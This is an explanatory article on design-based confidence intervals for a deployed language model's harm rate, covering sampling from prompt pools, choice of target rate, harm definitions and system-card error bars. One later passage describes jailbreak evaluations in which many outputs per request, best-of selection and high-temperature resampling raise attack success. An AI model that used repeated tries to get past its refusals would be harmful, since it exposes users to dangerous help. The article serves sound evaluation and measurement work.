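# Design-based confidence intervals for a deployed language model's harm rate

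## What a design-based interval is

Design-based inference estimates a property of a fixed, listed collection from a random sample of it, and a design-based interval is the error bar on that estimate. All the probability in the method comes from the sampling. Survey statisticians have used the method for about ninety years to study workers, farms and households. It also suits the safety testing of large language models, where the collection is a list of prompts and the property is how often a model responds to them harmfully.

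Suppose an evaluator has a list of 2,000 prompts that people might use to get dangerous help from a chatbot. Running and grading all of them would cost too much, so the evaluator runs 400 and finds 12 harmful responses, a sample harm rate of 3 percent. Whoever decides whether the chatbot stays in service wants to know how far the rate over all 2,000 prompts might be from 3 percent.

Suppose an evaluator runs 400 of the 2,000 prompts on a list and gets 12 harmful responses. The harm rate over the whole list could be anywhere from 0.6 percent (12 in 2,000), if the other 1,600 prompts would all get safe responses, to 80.6 percent (1,612 in 2,000), if they would all get harmful ones. To narrow this range, the evaluator has to use how the 400 prompts were picked. If they were drawn at random from a list with a harm rate of 10 percent, a typical sample would give about 40 harmful responses, and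 a sample with as few as 12 would hardly ever occur. So a rate of 10 percent or more is not believable.

### A fixed table, mostly unseen

The list of prompts, called the prompt pool, can be written as a table with N rows, one for each prompt. Each row has an entry y, which is 1 if the model would respond harmfully to that prompt and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call these entries potential outcomes because each one exists whether or not anyone runs the prompt.

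| Prompt | Potential outcome y | In the sample? | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | no | ? |
| 3 | 0 | no | ? |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 2,000 | 0 | no | ? |

The harm rate of the pool is the average of the second column, (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N)/N, which is unknown but fixed. Only the third column is random, and the evaluator controls it through a sampling design, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible sample. The simplest design gives every set of 400 prompts the same probability. Each prompt's chance of entering the sample, called its inclusion probability, is then 400/2,000, or one in five.

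In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) treat the complete evaluation set as a finite population with a fixed average. They require a confidence interval to contain that average at the stated rate over repeated samples.

### Every sample from a pool of five

If the pool is small enough, an evaluator can list every possible sample. Suppose the pool holds five prompts, A to E, and the model responds harmfully to B and D, so the pool's harm rate is 40 percent. The evaluator can run only two of the prompts, which gives ten possible pairs.

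| Samples | Harmful responses | Sample rate |
|---|---|---|
| AC, AE, CE | 0 | 0% |
| AB, AD, BC, BE, CD, DE | 1 | 50% |
| BD | 2 | 100% |

A sample of two runs can only give an estimate of 0, 50 or 100 percent, so none of the ten samples gives the right answer of 40 percent. But the average of their estimates is (3 × 0 + 6 × 50 + 1 × 100)/10 = 40 percent. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased when its average over all possible samples equals the true value.

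This is because every prompt appears in four of the ten samples, so each counts equally in the average over all ten. The same argument works for a pool of any size. If each prompt enters the sample with probability n/N, the expected number of harmful responses in the sample is n/N times the number in the pool. Dividing by n gives the pool's harm rate. The argument doesn't depend on the wording of the prompts. B and D could be the same request with one word changed, and the table above would look the same.

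### Coverage

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value, as with BD, so the evaluator also needs a range. A confidence interval is the range that a fixed rule assigns to a sample, and the rule gives one for every possible sample. The rule's coverage is the proportion of repeated random draws in which the range contains the true value.

One rule for the pool of five is to report the sample rate plus or minus 40 percentage points, cut off at 0 and 100. This gives a range of 0 to 40 percent if the sample has no harmful response, 10 to 90 percent if it has one, and 60 to 100 percent if it has two. The ranges are very wide because two runs provide little information. Nine of the ten possible samples give a range that includes the pool's rate of 40 percent, and only BD does not.

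The evaluator does not know that the pool holds two harmful prompts, so the rule has to work whatever the pool contains. With five prompts, it is easy to check every case.

| Harmful prompts in the pool | Pool harm rate | Samples with 0, 1 and 2 harmful responses | Samples whose range contains the pool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10, 0, 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 1 | 20% | 6, 4, 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 40% | 3, 6, 1 | 9 of 10 |
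| 3 | 60% | 1, 6, 3 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 80% | 0, 4, 6 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 100% | 0, 0, 10 | 10 of 10 |

The worst case is nine in ten, so the rule has coverage of at least 90 percent for every possible pool of five. Neyman (1934) set this standard in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, where he proposed the name "confidence interval". He required the frequency of wrong statements to stay within a limit chosen in advance, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard to intervals for language models in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. They call an interval honest if it reaches its stated coverage for every fixed set of outcomes, even if the outcomes depend on one another.

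The 90 percent is how often the rule gives a correct interval over repeated samples. An evaluator who draws BD reports 60 to 100 percent, is wrong, and cannot tell from the data. Neyman accepted that some of these statements must be false and that the evaluator knows how often that will happen in the long run. With 400 prompts drawn from 2,000, there are too many possible samples to list, so the evaluator uses a formula for the variance of the sample rate instead.

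### What replaces "independent and identically distributed"

Textbook intervals for a proportion usually assume that results are independent (one result carries no information about another) and identically distributed (every result follows the same probabilities), or iid. Prompt pools are unlikely to meet either condition. Evaluators tend to write prompts in families, say ten rewordings of one request, and a model that complies with the first will probably comply with the second. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing language models that screen research abstracts, advises against binomial intervals because they assume iid items, and a set of abstracts is unlikely to be iid.

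A design-based interval doesn't need the assumption because it treats the outcomes as fixed. Similar prompts may have similar outcomes, but the coverage calculation holds for any set of fixed outcomes.

The interval's validity depends on how the prompts are selected. *Causal Inference in Rebuilding and Extending the Recondite Bridge* (Mukerjee, Dasgupta and Rubin, 2016), which connects the theory of surveys to that of experiments, shows that unbiased estimation requires every unit to have a known selection probability greater than zero. A prompt with no chance of selection cannot affect the estimate, however harmful it is. If the probabilities are unknown, the evaluator cannot tell which kinds of prompt the sample over-represents, or correct for it.

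The draws need not be independent either. Once the evaluator has drawn B from the pool of five, one harmful prompt remains among four, so the chance of a harmful response on the second draw falls from two in five to one in four. The interval is still valid because the evaluator created this dependence and knows its exact size. The calculation above applies only to prompts drawn one at a time. Drawing whole families of prompts is a different design and needs a different formula.

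### Neyman's two papers

The idea of a fixed table with random selection first appeared in agriculture. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman wrote about how to compare crop varieties by sowing them on the plots of a field. Part of the paper was later published in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman imagined an urn for each variety, with one ball per plot showing the yield that variety would give there. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the balls for the same plot from all the others, since a plot can carry only one variety. The potential yields are fixed, and only the assignment of varieties to plots is random.

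With a single variety there is a single urn, and, as in the evaluator's scheme, fixed but unknown values are drawn without replacement. Splawa-Neyman showed that the average of the drawn values is an unbiased estimate of the average over the field. He also objected to treating yields from different plots as independent measurements of one true yield. Low and high yields often cluster across a field, as harmful responses may cluster in families of prompts.

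In 1923 the randomness was still theoretical. Fienberg and Tanur (1996) point out in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* that neither Neyman nor R. A. Fisher wrote that year about actually carrying out a randomization. Neyman later credited Fisher with seeing that an experiment without randomization has little value, no matter how people analyse the results.

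The 1934 paper applied the same reasoning to surveys of human populations. Each member of the population has a fixed value of some characteristic, and only who enters the sample varies. Neyman argued against purposive selection, in which the investigator picks groups whose averages match known averages for the whole population. His main example came from the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, who had to keep a sample of the 1921 census and chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts. Their sample matched the country well on the seven characteristics they had used to choose it, but often poorly on others.

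An evaluator does the same thing when picking 400 prompts by hand so that their topics and lengths resemble those of the full 2,000. Neyman granted that purposive samples sometimes give perfect results, but he attributed this to the investigator's intuition and good luck. He objected that their accuracy depends on hypotheses about how the matched characteristics relate to the one being studied, and that nobody can test those hypotheses without the extensive enquiry the sample was meant to avoid. For a study of Polish workers he recommended random selection instead, and the investigators drew 1,621 of 123,383 small districts.

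### The superpopulation alternative

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a language model evaluation as draws from an unseen superpopulation, an imagined infinite source of questions, rather than as a fixed pool. The randomness then lies in how the questions came to exist. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, describe such notions as "largely allegorical".

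The two approaches differ most clearly when the evaluator runs every prompt in the pool. If 60 of 2,000 responses are harmful, the pool's harm rate is exactly 3 percent, and a design-based interval for it has zero width. The usual superpopulation formula still gives 3 percent plus or minus about 0.75 points, because it treats the 2,000 prompts as a sample from a larger source whose harm rate is uncertain. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, discuss the same problem using data on all 50 US states. If the question is how an average differs between two groups of those states, the standard error should be zero. Researchers report a positive one anyway, which assumes a superpopulation that they may find hard to describe. Abadie and colleagues think it is better to decide first what to estimate.

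Few people care about 2,000 prompts for their own sake; they care about what users will type next month. A superpopulation interval helps with that only if the 2,000 prompts resemble random draws from what users will type, and a list written by a safety team does not. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for stopping an evaluation once its interval is narrow enough, treats the pool of prompts and its source separately. Its interval for the pool needs no iid assumption. A further correction, which does assume iid prompts, widens the interval to cover the source. Running more of the pool does not shrink that correction, because it depends on the size of the whole pool. Whether an evaluator should estimate the rate for the pool or for the source is a separate decision.

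The term "design-based" can mislead, because Abadie and colleagues reserve it for one of two kinds of uncertainty, which they illustrate with two tables. In the first table, the rows are the units of a finite population, with values for the sampled units and question marks for the rest. Another sample would put the question marks elsewhere. They call this uncertainty "sampling-based", and it is the kind faced by the evaluator with 2,000 prompts. In the second table, each unit has two potential outcomes, one with some treatment and one without, and the data include only one of the two. They call this uncertainty "design-based". An evaluator would face it when testing a safety filter by switching it on for a random half of the prompts. Even after running the whole pool, the evaluator would not know what each prompt would have produced under the other setting.

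Survey statisticians use "design-based" more widely, for any inference whose probability comes from a known random selection or assignment. A design-based interval for a harm rate takes its name from this usage. Confusingly, *Propensity Score Propagation* (Heng, Shen and Guo, 2026) lists "sampling-based" as another name for superpopulation inference. A reader who sees either term should check what the investigator randomized.

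### What the evaluator has to get right

The method doesn't require a model of the prompts, but it has four other requirements. If any of them isn't met, the interval may not have its stated coverage.

The evaluator needs to fix a complete list of the prompts in the pool before drawing the sample. The interval applies only to the prompts on that list. If a team adds prompts halfway through, after seeing which ones got harmful responses, there is no longer a single pool for the interval to describe.

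The selection has to actually be random. A random number generator with a recorded seed is enough. Taking the first 400 prompts doesn't qualify, nor does replacing prompts that time out with others that don't. Kawano and colleagues tested intervals from random samples on data where every outcome was already on file, so they could compare each interval with the truth. On a benchmark with 34 types of task, they drew simple random samples within each type. Nominal 95 percent intervals around the plain sample average contained the true average 93.5 percent of the time when the samples held a tenth of the questions, and 95.2 percent of the time when they held three tenths.

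They then sampled from conversations in which users had rated every response, making rejected responses about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones. Treating these samples as random pushed coverage well below 95 percent. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and they narrow the interval around the wrong number. A company that grades only the conversations users complained about has the same problem, and probably a worse one. An evaluator who doesn't know the selection probabilities but can estimate them can correct some of the bias, though Heng and colleagues warn that treating the estimates as the true probabilities can leave coverage substantially too low.

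Each prompt must also have one well-defined outcome. Aronow and colleagues explain why this condition matters even in a survey. In their example, a researcher puts ten former rebel groups in random order, visits the first three, and asks how many members each had. What group three would report is well defined only if its answer does not depend on which other groups the researcher visits, or on whether group three comes first or last. A chatbot that carries memory over from one prompt to the next breaks this condition. A chatbot that refuses a request one day and grants it the next also breaks it, unless the evaluator redefines the outcome as a probability or fixes the random seeds for each response in advance.

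Last, the label has to be correct. A program can check some tasks against a known answer, but deciding whether a response is harmful usually takes a judge, either a person or another model. If the judge misses a third of the harmful responses and makes no other mistakes, the interval will have its stated coverage for the rate at which the judge reports harm, which is a third lower than the true harm rate.

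## Deciding which harm rate to estimate

The evaluator who ran all 2,000 prompts got 60 harmful responses, a harm rate of 3 percent. The uncertainty in that figure depends on what the evaluator wants it to describe. It could describe only those 2,000 outputs. It could also describe the model's tendency to respond harmfully to those prompts, its tendency to do so on similar prompts, or its behaviour with real users next month.

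### Four harm rates

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can get a refusal on the first run and instructions on the second. Let y be the result of one particular run of a prompt, coded 1 or 0 as before, and let p be the probability that a run gives a harmful response. The evaluator can then choose among four harm rates:

- The recorded rate, (y₁ + … + y_N)/N, is the share of harmful responses in one table of outputs, with one output for each prompt in the pool.
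- The expected rate, (p₁ + … + p_N)/N, is the average probability of harm over the same prompts. Recorded rates would average out to it if somebody ran the whole pool again and again.
- The superpopulation rate, E[p(X)], is the average probability of harm when X is a random draw from a superpopulation of similar prompts.
- The live rate, (q₁ + … + q_M)/M, is the average over the M requests that users will send in some future period. Here q is the probability that the system then in service responds harmfully to a request.

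All four rates can equal 3 percent and still need very different margins of error. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 prompts never get a harmful response, 20 always do, and 80 do half the time. The expected rate is (20 + 40)/2,000, or 3 percent. The recorded rate is also 3 percent if 40 of the 80 uncertain prompts happened to get a harmful response. As before, the recorded rate has no margin of error.

As an estimate of the expected rate, the same 3 percent has a 95 percent margin of about 0.44 points. Each of the 80 uncertain prompts has an even chance of producing a harmful response, so another run of the pool would usually give between 51 and 69 harmful responses. The margin for the superpopulation rate is the 0.75 points given earlier. A margin for the live rate can't be calculated from the table.

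A design-based interval covers the recorded rate. It can also cover the expected rate if the calculation adds a second variance for the model's randomness. It can't cover the superpopulation rate, because nobody drew the 2,000 prompts at random from a larger set. If somebody did draw them from a longer list, that list can serve as the pool. For the live rate, a company can sample at random from last month's logged requests and get a valid interval for that month. Next month's requests aren't on any list yet, so extending the estimate to them requires other evidence.

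The choice of rate depends on whether a repetition of the test would use the same problems. If it would, because the problems themselves are of interest, Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends estimating the rate on the fixed set. Examples are comparing two models on the same published benchmark and auditing a bank of test items. If the problems stand in for a wider population of tasks, Ye recommends estimating the superpopulation rate.

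### The case for a superpopulation

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* explains why an evaluator might prefer the superpopulation rate. People run an evaluation to learn about an underlying skill, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than about the particular questions. If the questions are a random draw from a larger source, the average score estimates that skill. The evaluator can then use ordinary statistics to calculate a standard error (the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n), test the difference between two models, and work out how many questions an evaluation needs.

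Under the same assumption, the variance of a score is the variance of p between prompts plus the average of p(1 − p). The second term, the run variance W, reflects how much the response to a single prompt changes from run to run. In the example above, the total variance of 0.0291 is 0.0191 between prompts plus 0.0100 within them. Dividing the total by 2,000, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of 0.75 points. The same calculation with W alone gives 0.44 points.

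The weak point is the assumption that the questions were drawn at random. Test questions often come in groups, and for these the paper recommends a clustered standard error, which treats each group as one draw. On MGSM, a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, it was 3.05 times. But the clustered standard error still assumes that the groups were drawn at random, which isn't true of a safety team's own list of questions.

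### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on this choice, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions like them. If we count harmful responses instead of correct answers, benchmark accuracy becomes the expected rate and generalized accuracy becomes the superpopulation rate. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

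NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. For benchmark accuracy, the usual standard error gave intervals much wider than valid ones. Scores vary between questions largely because some questions are harder than others, but every run of the benchmark uses the same questions, so this variation isn't uncertainty about the average. Ye gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every repetition gives exactly 50 percent, yet the usual formula uses the largest variance a yes-or-no score can have.

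The usual intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but Keller and colleagues get narrower ones from generalized linear mixed models. In these models, the log-odds of a correct answer to question i are usually a + bᵢ, where a is the language model's overall level and bᵢ is the effect of question i. The analyst treats the question effects as independent draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread from the data.

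The fitted model also shows how much of the variation is within questions and how much is between them. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with judgments of logical validity. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. If the two tasks had equal averages and equal numbers of questions, the table task would therefore get the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy.

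NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than plain averages, but says analysts can check some of them. Those checks are harder in harm testing. Ten rewordings of one request don't have independent effects unless the analyst adds a term for that family of prompts, and 60 harmful responses among 2,000 give little information about the shape of a distribution. If the assumptions are wrong, the interval may not achieve its stated coverage, even if the evaluator sampled the prompts carefully.

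### What the wrong interval costs

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much interval widths differ between the two targets. They ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, five times under each of two prompts, which gave 15,840 graded runs. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6 percent of its 495 runs under one prompt. The right interval for that rate is about 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the 99 problems themselves. A binomial interval that treats all 495 runs as independent is 8.6 points wide.

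Across the 14 models with comparable settings, the pooled interval was a median 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. Both errors occur because runs of the same problem mostly agree. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. Five agreeing runs provide little more evidence about new problems than one run does, but the pooled formula counts them as five independent observations, which makes the interval too narrow. The same agreement means that the score on the same 99 problems would hardly change if the runs were repeated, so the pooled interval is too wide for the fixed set. With R runs of each of N problems, the correct variance for the fixed set is W/(NR), where W is the average within-problem variance.

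Zhou and colleagues then simulated 1,000 datasets with variances matched to one of the models, Qwen-Plus, and counted how often nominal 95 percent intervals contained each average.

| Interval | Contains the average for the 99 problems | Contains the average for new problems | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled binomial | 100.0% | 66.6% | 8.4 |
| Fixed set, from W | 93.6% | 34.7% | 4.1 |
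| Bootstrap over problems and runs | 100.0% | 95.6% | 17.3 |

The fixed-set interval covers its own target at roughly the intended rate but misses the other target about two times in three. A reader who sees only "plus or minus 2 points" cannot tell which average the evaluator meant to estimate. Even the widest interval depends on what Zhou and colleagues call an idealisation, because they used the most recent problems instead of sampling from a defined population.

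### Defining the pool

The definitions of the recorded and expected rates include the list of prompts, so the evaluator should save each prompt exactly as the model will receive it, with any earlier turns, attached files and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The definition should also include the system's settings. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a harm rate can change with the elicitation method, scoring rule, threat model or sampling protocol while the model stays the same.

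*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to make results less noisy. It gives an example of a true-or-false test in which going from temperature 1 to 0 raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. The effect on a harm rate could be worse. If every prompt had a 10 percent chance of a harmful one-word answer, the measured harm rate would be zero at temperature 0, because the model would always give its most likely answer.

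Someone also has to read the prompts to check that complying with them would be harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found requests for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. When such prompts are in the pool, ordinary helpful answers raise the harm rate.

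Removing broken or harmless prompts before the draw is fine and only changes the pool, but removing them after seeing the results is riskier. Zhou and colleagues began with 100 problems and dropped one problem for every model because five requests to GPT-4.1 returned nothing. They disclosed the removal, which changed a model's pass rate by at most 0.72 percentage points. A shift that size would be about a quarter of a 3 percent harm rate. In a safety test, the prompts that time out may well be the ones the model answers at length and in detail. An evaluator can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how to score a missing response.

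The evaluator also has to decide how to count duplicates. If a pool of 2,000 requests contains 100 rewordings of one request and the model complies with all of them, that request alone adds 5 percentage points to the harm rate. If the evaluator keeps one wording and drops the other 99, it adds about 0.05 points. Keeping all 100 makes sense if users ask in many ways, but less sense if the wordings are there because a script could easily produce them. A compromise is to keep them all and give each a weight of 1/100.

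With weights, the recorded rate becomes (w₁y₁ + … + w_N y_N)/(w₁ + … + w_N). Suppose half the prompts ask about drug doses, with a harm rate of 5 percent, and half about weapons, with a harm rate of 1 percent. Equal weights give 3 percent. If 95 percent of users' requests on these two topics concern drugs, weighting by use gives 4.8 percent. If the evaluator counts a harmful weapons response as nine times as bad as a harmful drug response, weighting by severity gives 1.4 percent. This last figure is no longer a share of prompts or requests, so it needs another name, such as a severity score. The evaluator can compute a design-based interval for any of these figures, as long as the weights are fixed before anyone looks at the results. Publishing the rates for drugs and weapons separately lets readers apply their own weights.

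### What counts as one harmful event

The value of y in all these formulas depends on how harm is defined. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Some definitions count any response that isn't a refusal as harmful, while others count only responses that could plausibly hurt someone. If a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, the joke is harmful under the first definition and probably not under the second.

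Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic judges to identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3, one judge gave a harm rate of 1.9 percent and another gave 7.7 percent, while a human annotator put it at 5.0 percent. Some of that gap comes from mistakes by the judges, but the cutoff for harm is a matter of definition and had a large effect by itself. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. That difference of 3.3 points is much larger than the binomial margin for 1,000 responses at 4.6 percent, which is about 1.3 points.

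The number of tries per request is also part of the definition. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals. The newer technique had a success rate of 89 percent, compared with 31 percent for the older one. But the original researchers had scored the older technique on a single output per request. For the newer one, they generated 392 outputs per request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and counted a success if that output was harmful.

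If a prompt has probability p of producing a harmful response on each of K independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1 percent and K at 392, this is 98 percent. Suppose the 1,900 safe prompts in the pool of 2,000 each had a 1 percent chance of a harmful response per try instead of none. The expected harm rate for one try would rise from 3 to just under 4 percent, while the expected share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 392 tries would rise from 5 to 98 percent.

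Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one harmful response to 83 percent of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on that model, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to jailbreak technique may have come from trying many times. A rate over many tries makes sense to estimate if the worry is a determined attacker, but it isn't comparable with a rate for one try.

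### Reading the error bar in a system card

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The rate was 96.65% (± 0.15%) without a system prompt and 99.20% (± 0.07%) with a near-final version of the system prompt for Anthropic's website, claude.ai, so the harm rates were 3.35% and 0.80%. The section with these results doesn't define the ± or give the number of prompts.

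Anthropic may have calculated the ± with a pooled formula that counts two responses to the same prompt as independent. This is a guess based on the size of the margins. If the ± is a 95 percent binomial margin, 0.15 points implies about 55,000 responses. Anthropic tested Sonnet and Opus models with "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) both on and off and combined the results, while it tested other models only with thinking on. The same calculation gives 51,000 to 56,000 responses for the combined models and 26,000 to 27,000 for the thinking-only ones. If the ± is one standard error instead, all the counts fall to about a quarter, but the combined models still have about twice as many responses. A pooled formula would produce this twofold difference. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of margin wrong for both the fixed set and new problems.

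If the target is the recorded rate and Anthropic ran its whole set of prompts, the margin of error should be zero. If the target is the expected rate, the margin should reflect only how much the score would vary if Anthropic reran the same prompts. Estimating that variation requires repeated runs under each setting. The margin would probably be smaller than 0.15 points, since many prompts are likely to get the same verdict every time.

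To estimate the superpopulation rate, the prompts must represent all harmful requests of these 16 kinds in these seven languages. A margin of 0.15 points is then probably too small. If the seven language versions are translations of the same requests, and results cluster as they did on MGSM, the margin would be about 0.28 points.

No way of calculating the ± would make the interval cover the harm rate in deployment. Every prompt in this test is a harmful request, but most of what users type is not, so 3.35 percent is far from the share of conversations that go wrong. Anthropic also ran the test without the safeguards it uses in production.

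The choice of system matters far more here than the choice of margin. Adding the claude.ai system prompt lowers the harm rate by 2.55 points, which is 17 times the margin of error reported for the model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with the same weights but different safeguards, and states which of them Anthropic tested in each evaluation.

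The pool also changes. Anthropic notes that its results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it updates its evaluations. A comparison of Sonnet 5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, should therefore use the 96.65 and 97.71 percent in the June 2026 table rather than the older card's figure.

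## Computing the interval from a simple random sample

The evaluator with 2,000 prompts ran 400 of them, drawn at random, and found 12 harmful responses. Suppose the target is the recorded rate for the whole pool, so each prompt has one fixed outcome. If the chatbot's outputs are random, the evaluator can fix the outcomes by storing the first response to each prompt and never replacing it. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027), which describes a database system that reuses a language model's earlier answers, suggests either storing the answers or fixing the model, prompt and decoding procedure. With the outcomes fixed, the interval depends only on the size of the pool, the size of the sample and the count of harmful responses.

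### The variance of the sample rate

Let Zᵢ be 1 if prompt i enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The sample rate is (Z₁y₁ + … + Z_N y_N)/n. Since the y's are fixed, all of the sample rate's variance comes from the Z's. Each Z has variance f(1 − f), where f = n/N is the sampled fraction.

The Z's depend on one another, because exactly n of them equal 1 in every sample. Their sum never changes, so the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances must add up to zero. Every pair has the same covariance, which must therefore be −f(1 − f)/(N − 1). The variance of the harmful count Z₁y₁ + … + Z_N y_N is then

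f(1 − f) × [sum of yᵢ² − (sum of yᵢyⱼ over all i ≠ j)/(N − 1)] = n(1 − n/N)S².

Here S² is the sum of the squared differences between the y's and the pool's harm rate, divided by N − 1. Dividing the variance of the sample total by n² gives the variance of the sample rate, (1 − n/N)S²/n.

We can check the formula on the pool of five prompts, which has a harm rate of 40 percent. S² is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16)/4 = 0.3, so the formula gives (1 − 2/5) × 0.3/2 = 0.09. The ten possible samples gave estimates of 0 three times, 50 percent six times and 100 percent once. The average squared distance of these estimates from 40 percent is also 0.09.

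The factor 1 − n/N is the finite population correction, which applies because the evaluator is uncertain only about the prompts that they haven't run. The pool's rate is a weighted average of the rate among the sampled prompts and the rate among the rest. The error of the sample rate therefore equals (1 − n/N) times the difference between those two rates, and it is zero when the evaluator has run every prompt in the pool.

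To use the formula, the evaluator replaces S² with its unbiased estimate s², the variance of the sampled outcomes. With 12 harmful responses in 400, s² is (400/399) × 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0292. The standard error is √(0.0292/400), or 0.85 percentage points, without the correction and 0.76 points with it. Using the corrected standard error, the usual 95 percent interval, 3 percent plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 1.50 to 4.50 percent.

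The correction matters only if the sample is a sizeable part of the pool. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it reduces the standard error by 5 percent when the sample is a tenth of the pool and by 29 percent when it is half. In the 2,000-prompt example, the reduction is about 11 percent. If the pool held two million prompts, a sample of 400 would still give a standard error of 0.85 points, so precision depends mostly on the number of prompts run. To get a margin of plus or minus 1 point at a harm rate of 3 percent, an evaluator would need about 1,120 prompts from a very large pool, or about 720 from a pool of 2,000.

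Software often leaves the correction out. A bootstrap redraws the sampled outcomes with replacement many times and measures how much their average varies. It does not use the pool's size, so it estimates the uncorrected variance. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* therefore multiplies the bootstrap standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). The correction reduces only the uncertainty from sampling prompts, so if outputs vary from run to run, that variance needs to be handled separately. The formula also assumes that every prompt was equally likely to be sampled.

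### When the normal approximation holds

The plus-or-minus interval assumes that the sample rate roughly follows a normal distribution. Li and Ding (2016), in *General forms of finite population central limit theorems*, state a condition for this that goes back to the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek. Imagine a series of ever larger pools and samples. The sample average approaches a normal distribution if

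(largest squared distance of any outcome from the pool average)/S² ÷ min(n, N − n)

shrinks to zero. In other words, no single prompt may account for much of the total variation. The smaller of n and N − n appears because the unsampled prompts are also a random sample, and an average over just a few of them wouldn't be normal either.

When harm is rare, the ratio is large because harmful prompts are few and each is far from the average. For a sample of up to half the pool, the ratio is close to one divided by the expected number of harmful responses in the sample. That is about 1/12 if the pool of 2,000 holds 60 harmful prompts and about 1 if it holds five. *GoCo* (2026), a method for releasing gene annotations at a controlled error rate, uses a simpler sufficient condition for outcomes between 0 and 1, which is that n(1 − n/N) times the pool variance grows without limit. For a harm rate,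 this product is essentially the variance of the harmful count, which is only 9.3 in a pool with 60 harmful prompts.

Neither condition specifies how large is large enough. For a pool of 2,000 and a sample of 400, the evaluator can directly calculate the true coverage of the nominal 95 percent interval.

| Harmful prompts in the pool | Expected in the sample | Coverage of the normal interval |
|---|---|---|
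| 60 | 12 | 92.6% |
| 20 | 4 | 92.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 89.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 67.2% |

In the last row, the sample contains none of the five harmful prompts about 33 percent of the time. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, so the evaluator reports a harm rate of zero with no margin of error.

The interval also misses below the true rate more often than above it, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. With 60 harmful prompts in the pool, 6.4 percent of samples give an interval entirely below the true rate, and 1.0 percent give one entirely above it. A sample that happens to contain few harmful prompts produces both a low estimate and a small standard error, so its interval is too low and too short.

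### The exact interval

The evaluator can avoid the approximation because the exact distribution of the count is known. If M of the N prompts are harmful, the probability that a sample of n contains exactly x of them is

P_M(x) = C(M, x) × C(N − M, n − x)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The numerator counts the samples with x harmful prompts and n − x safe ones, and the denominator counts all samples.

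To get an interval, the evaluator tests every possible value of M and keeps the ones that the data don't contradict. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, give the standard version, which allows an error of 2.5 percent on each side:

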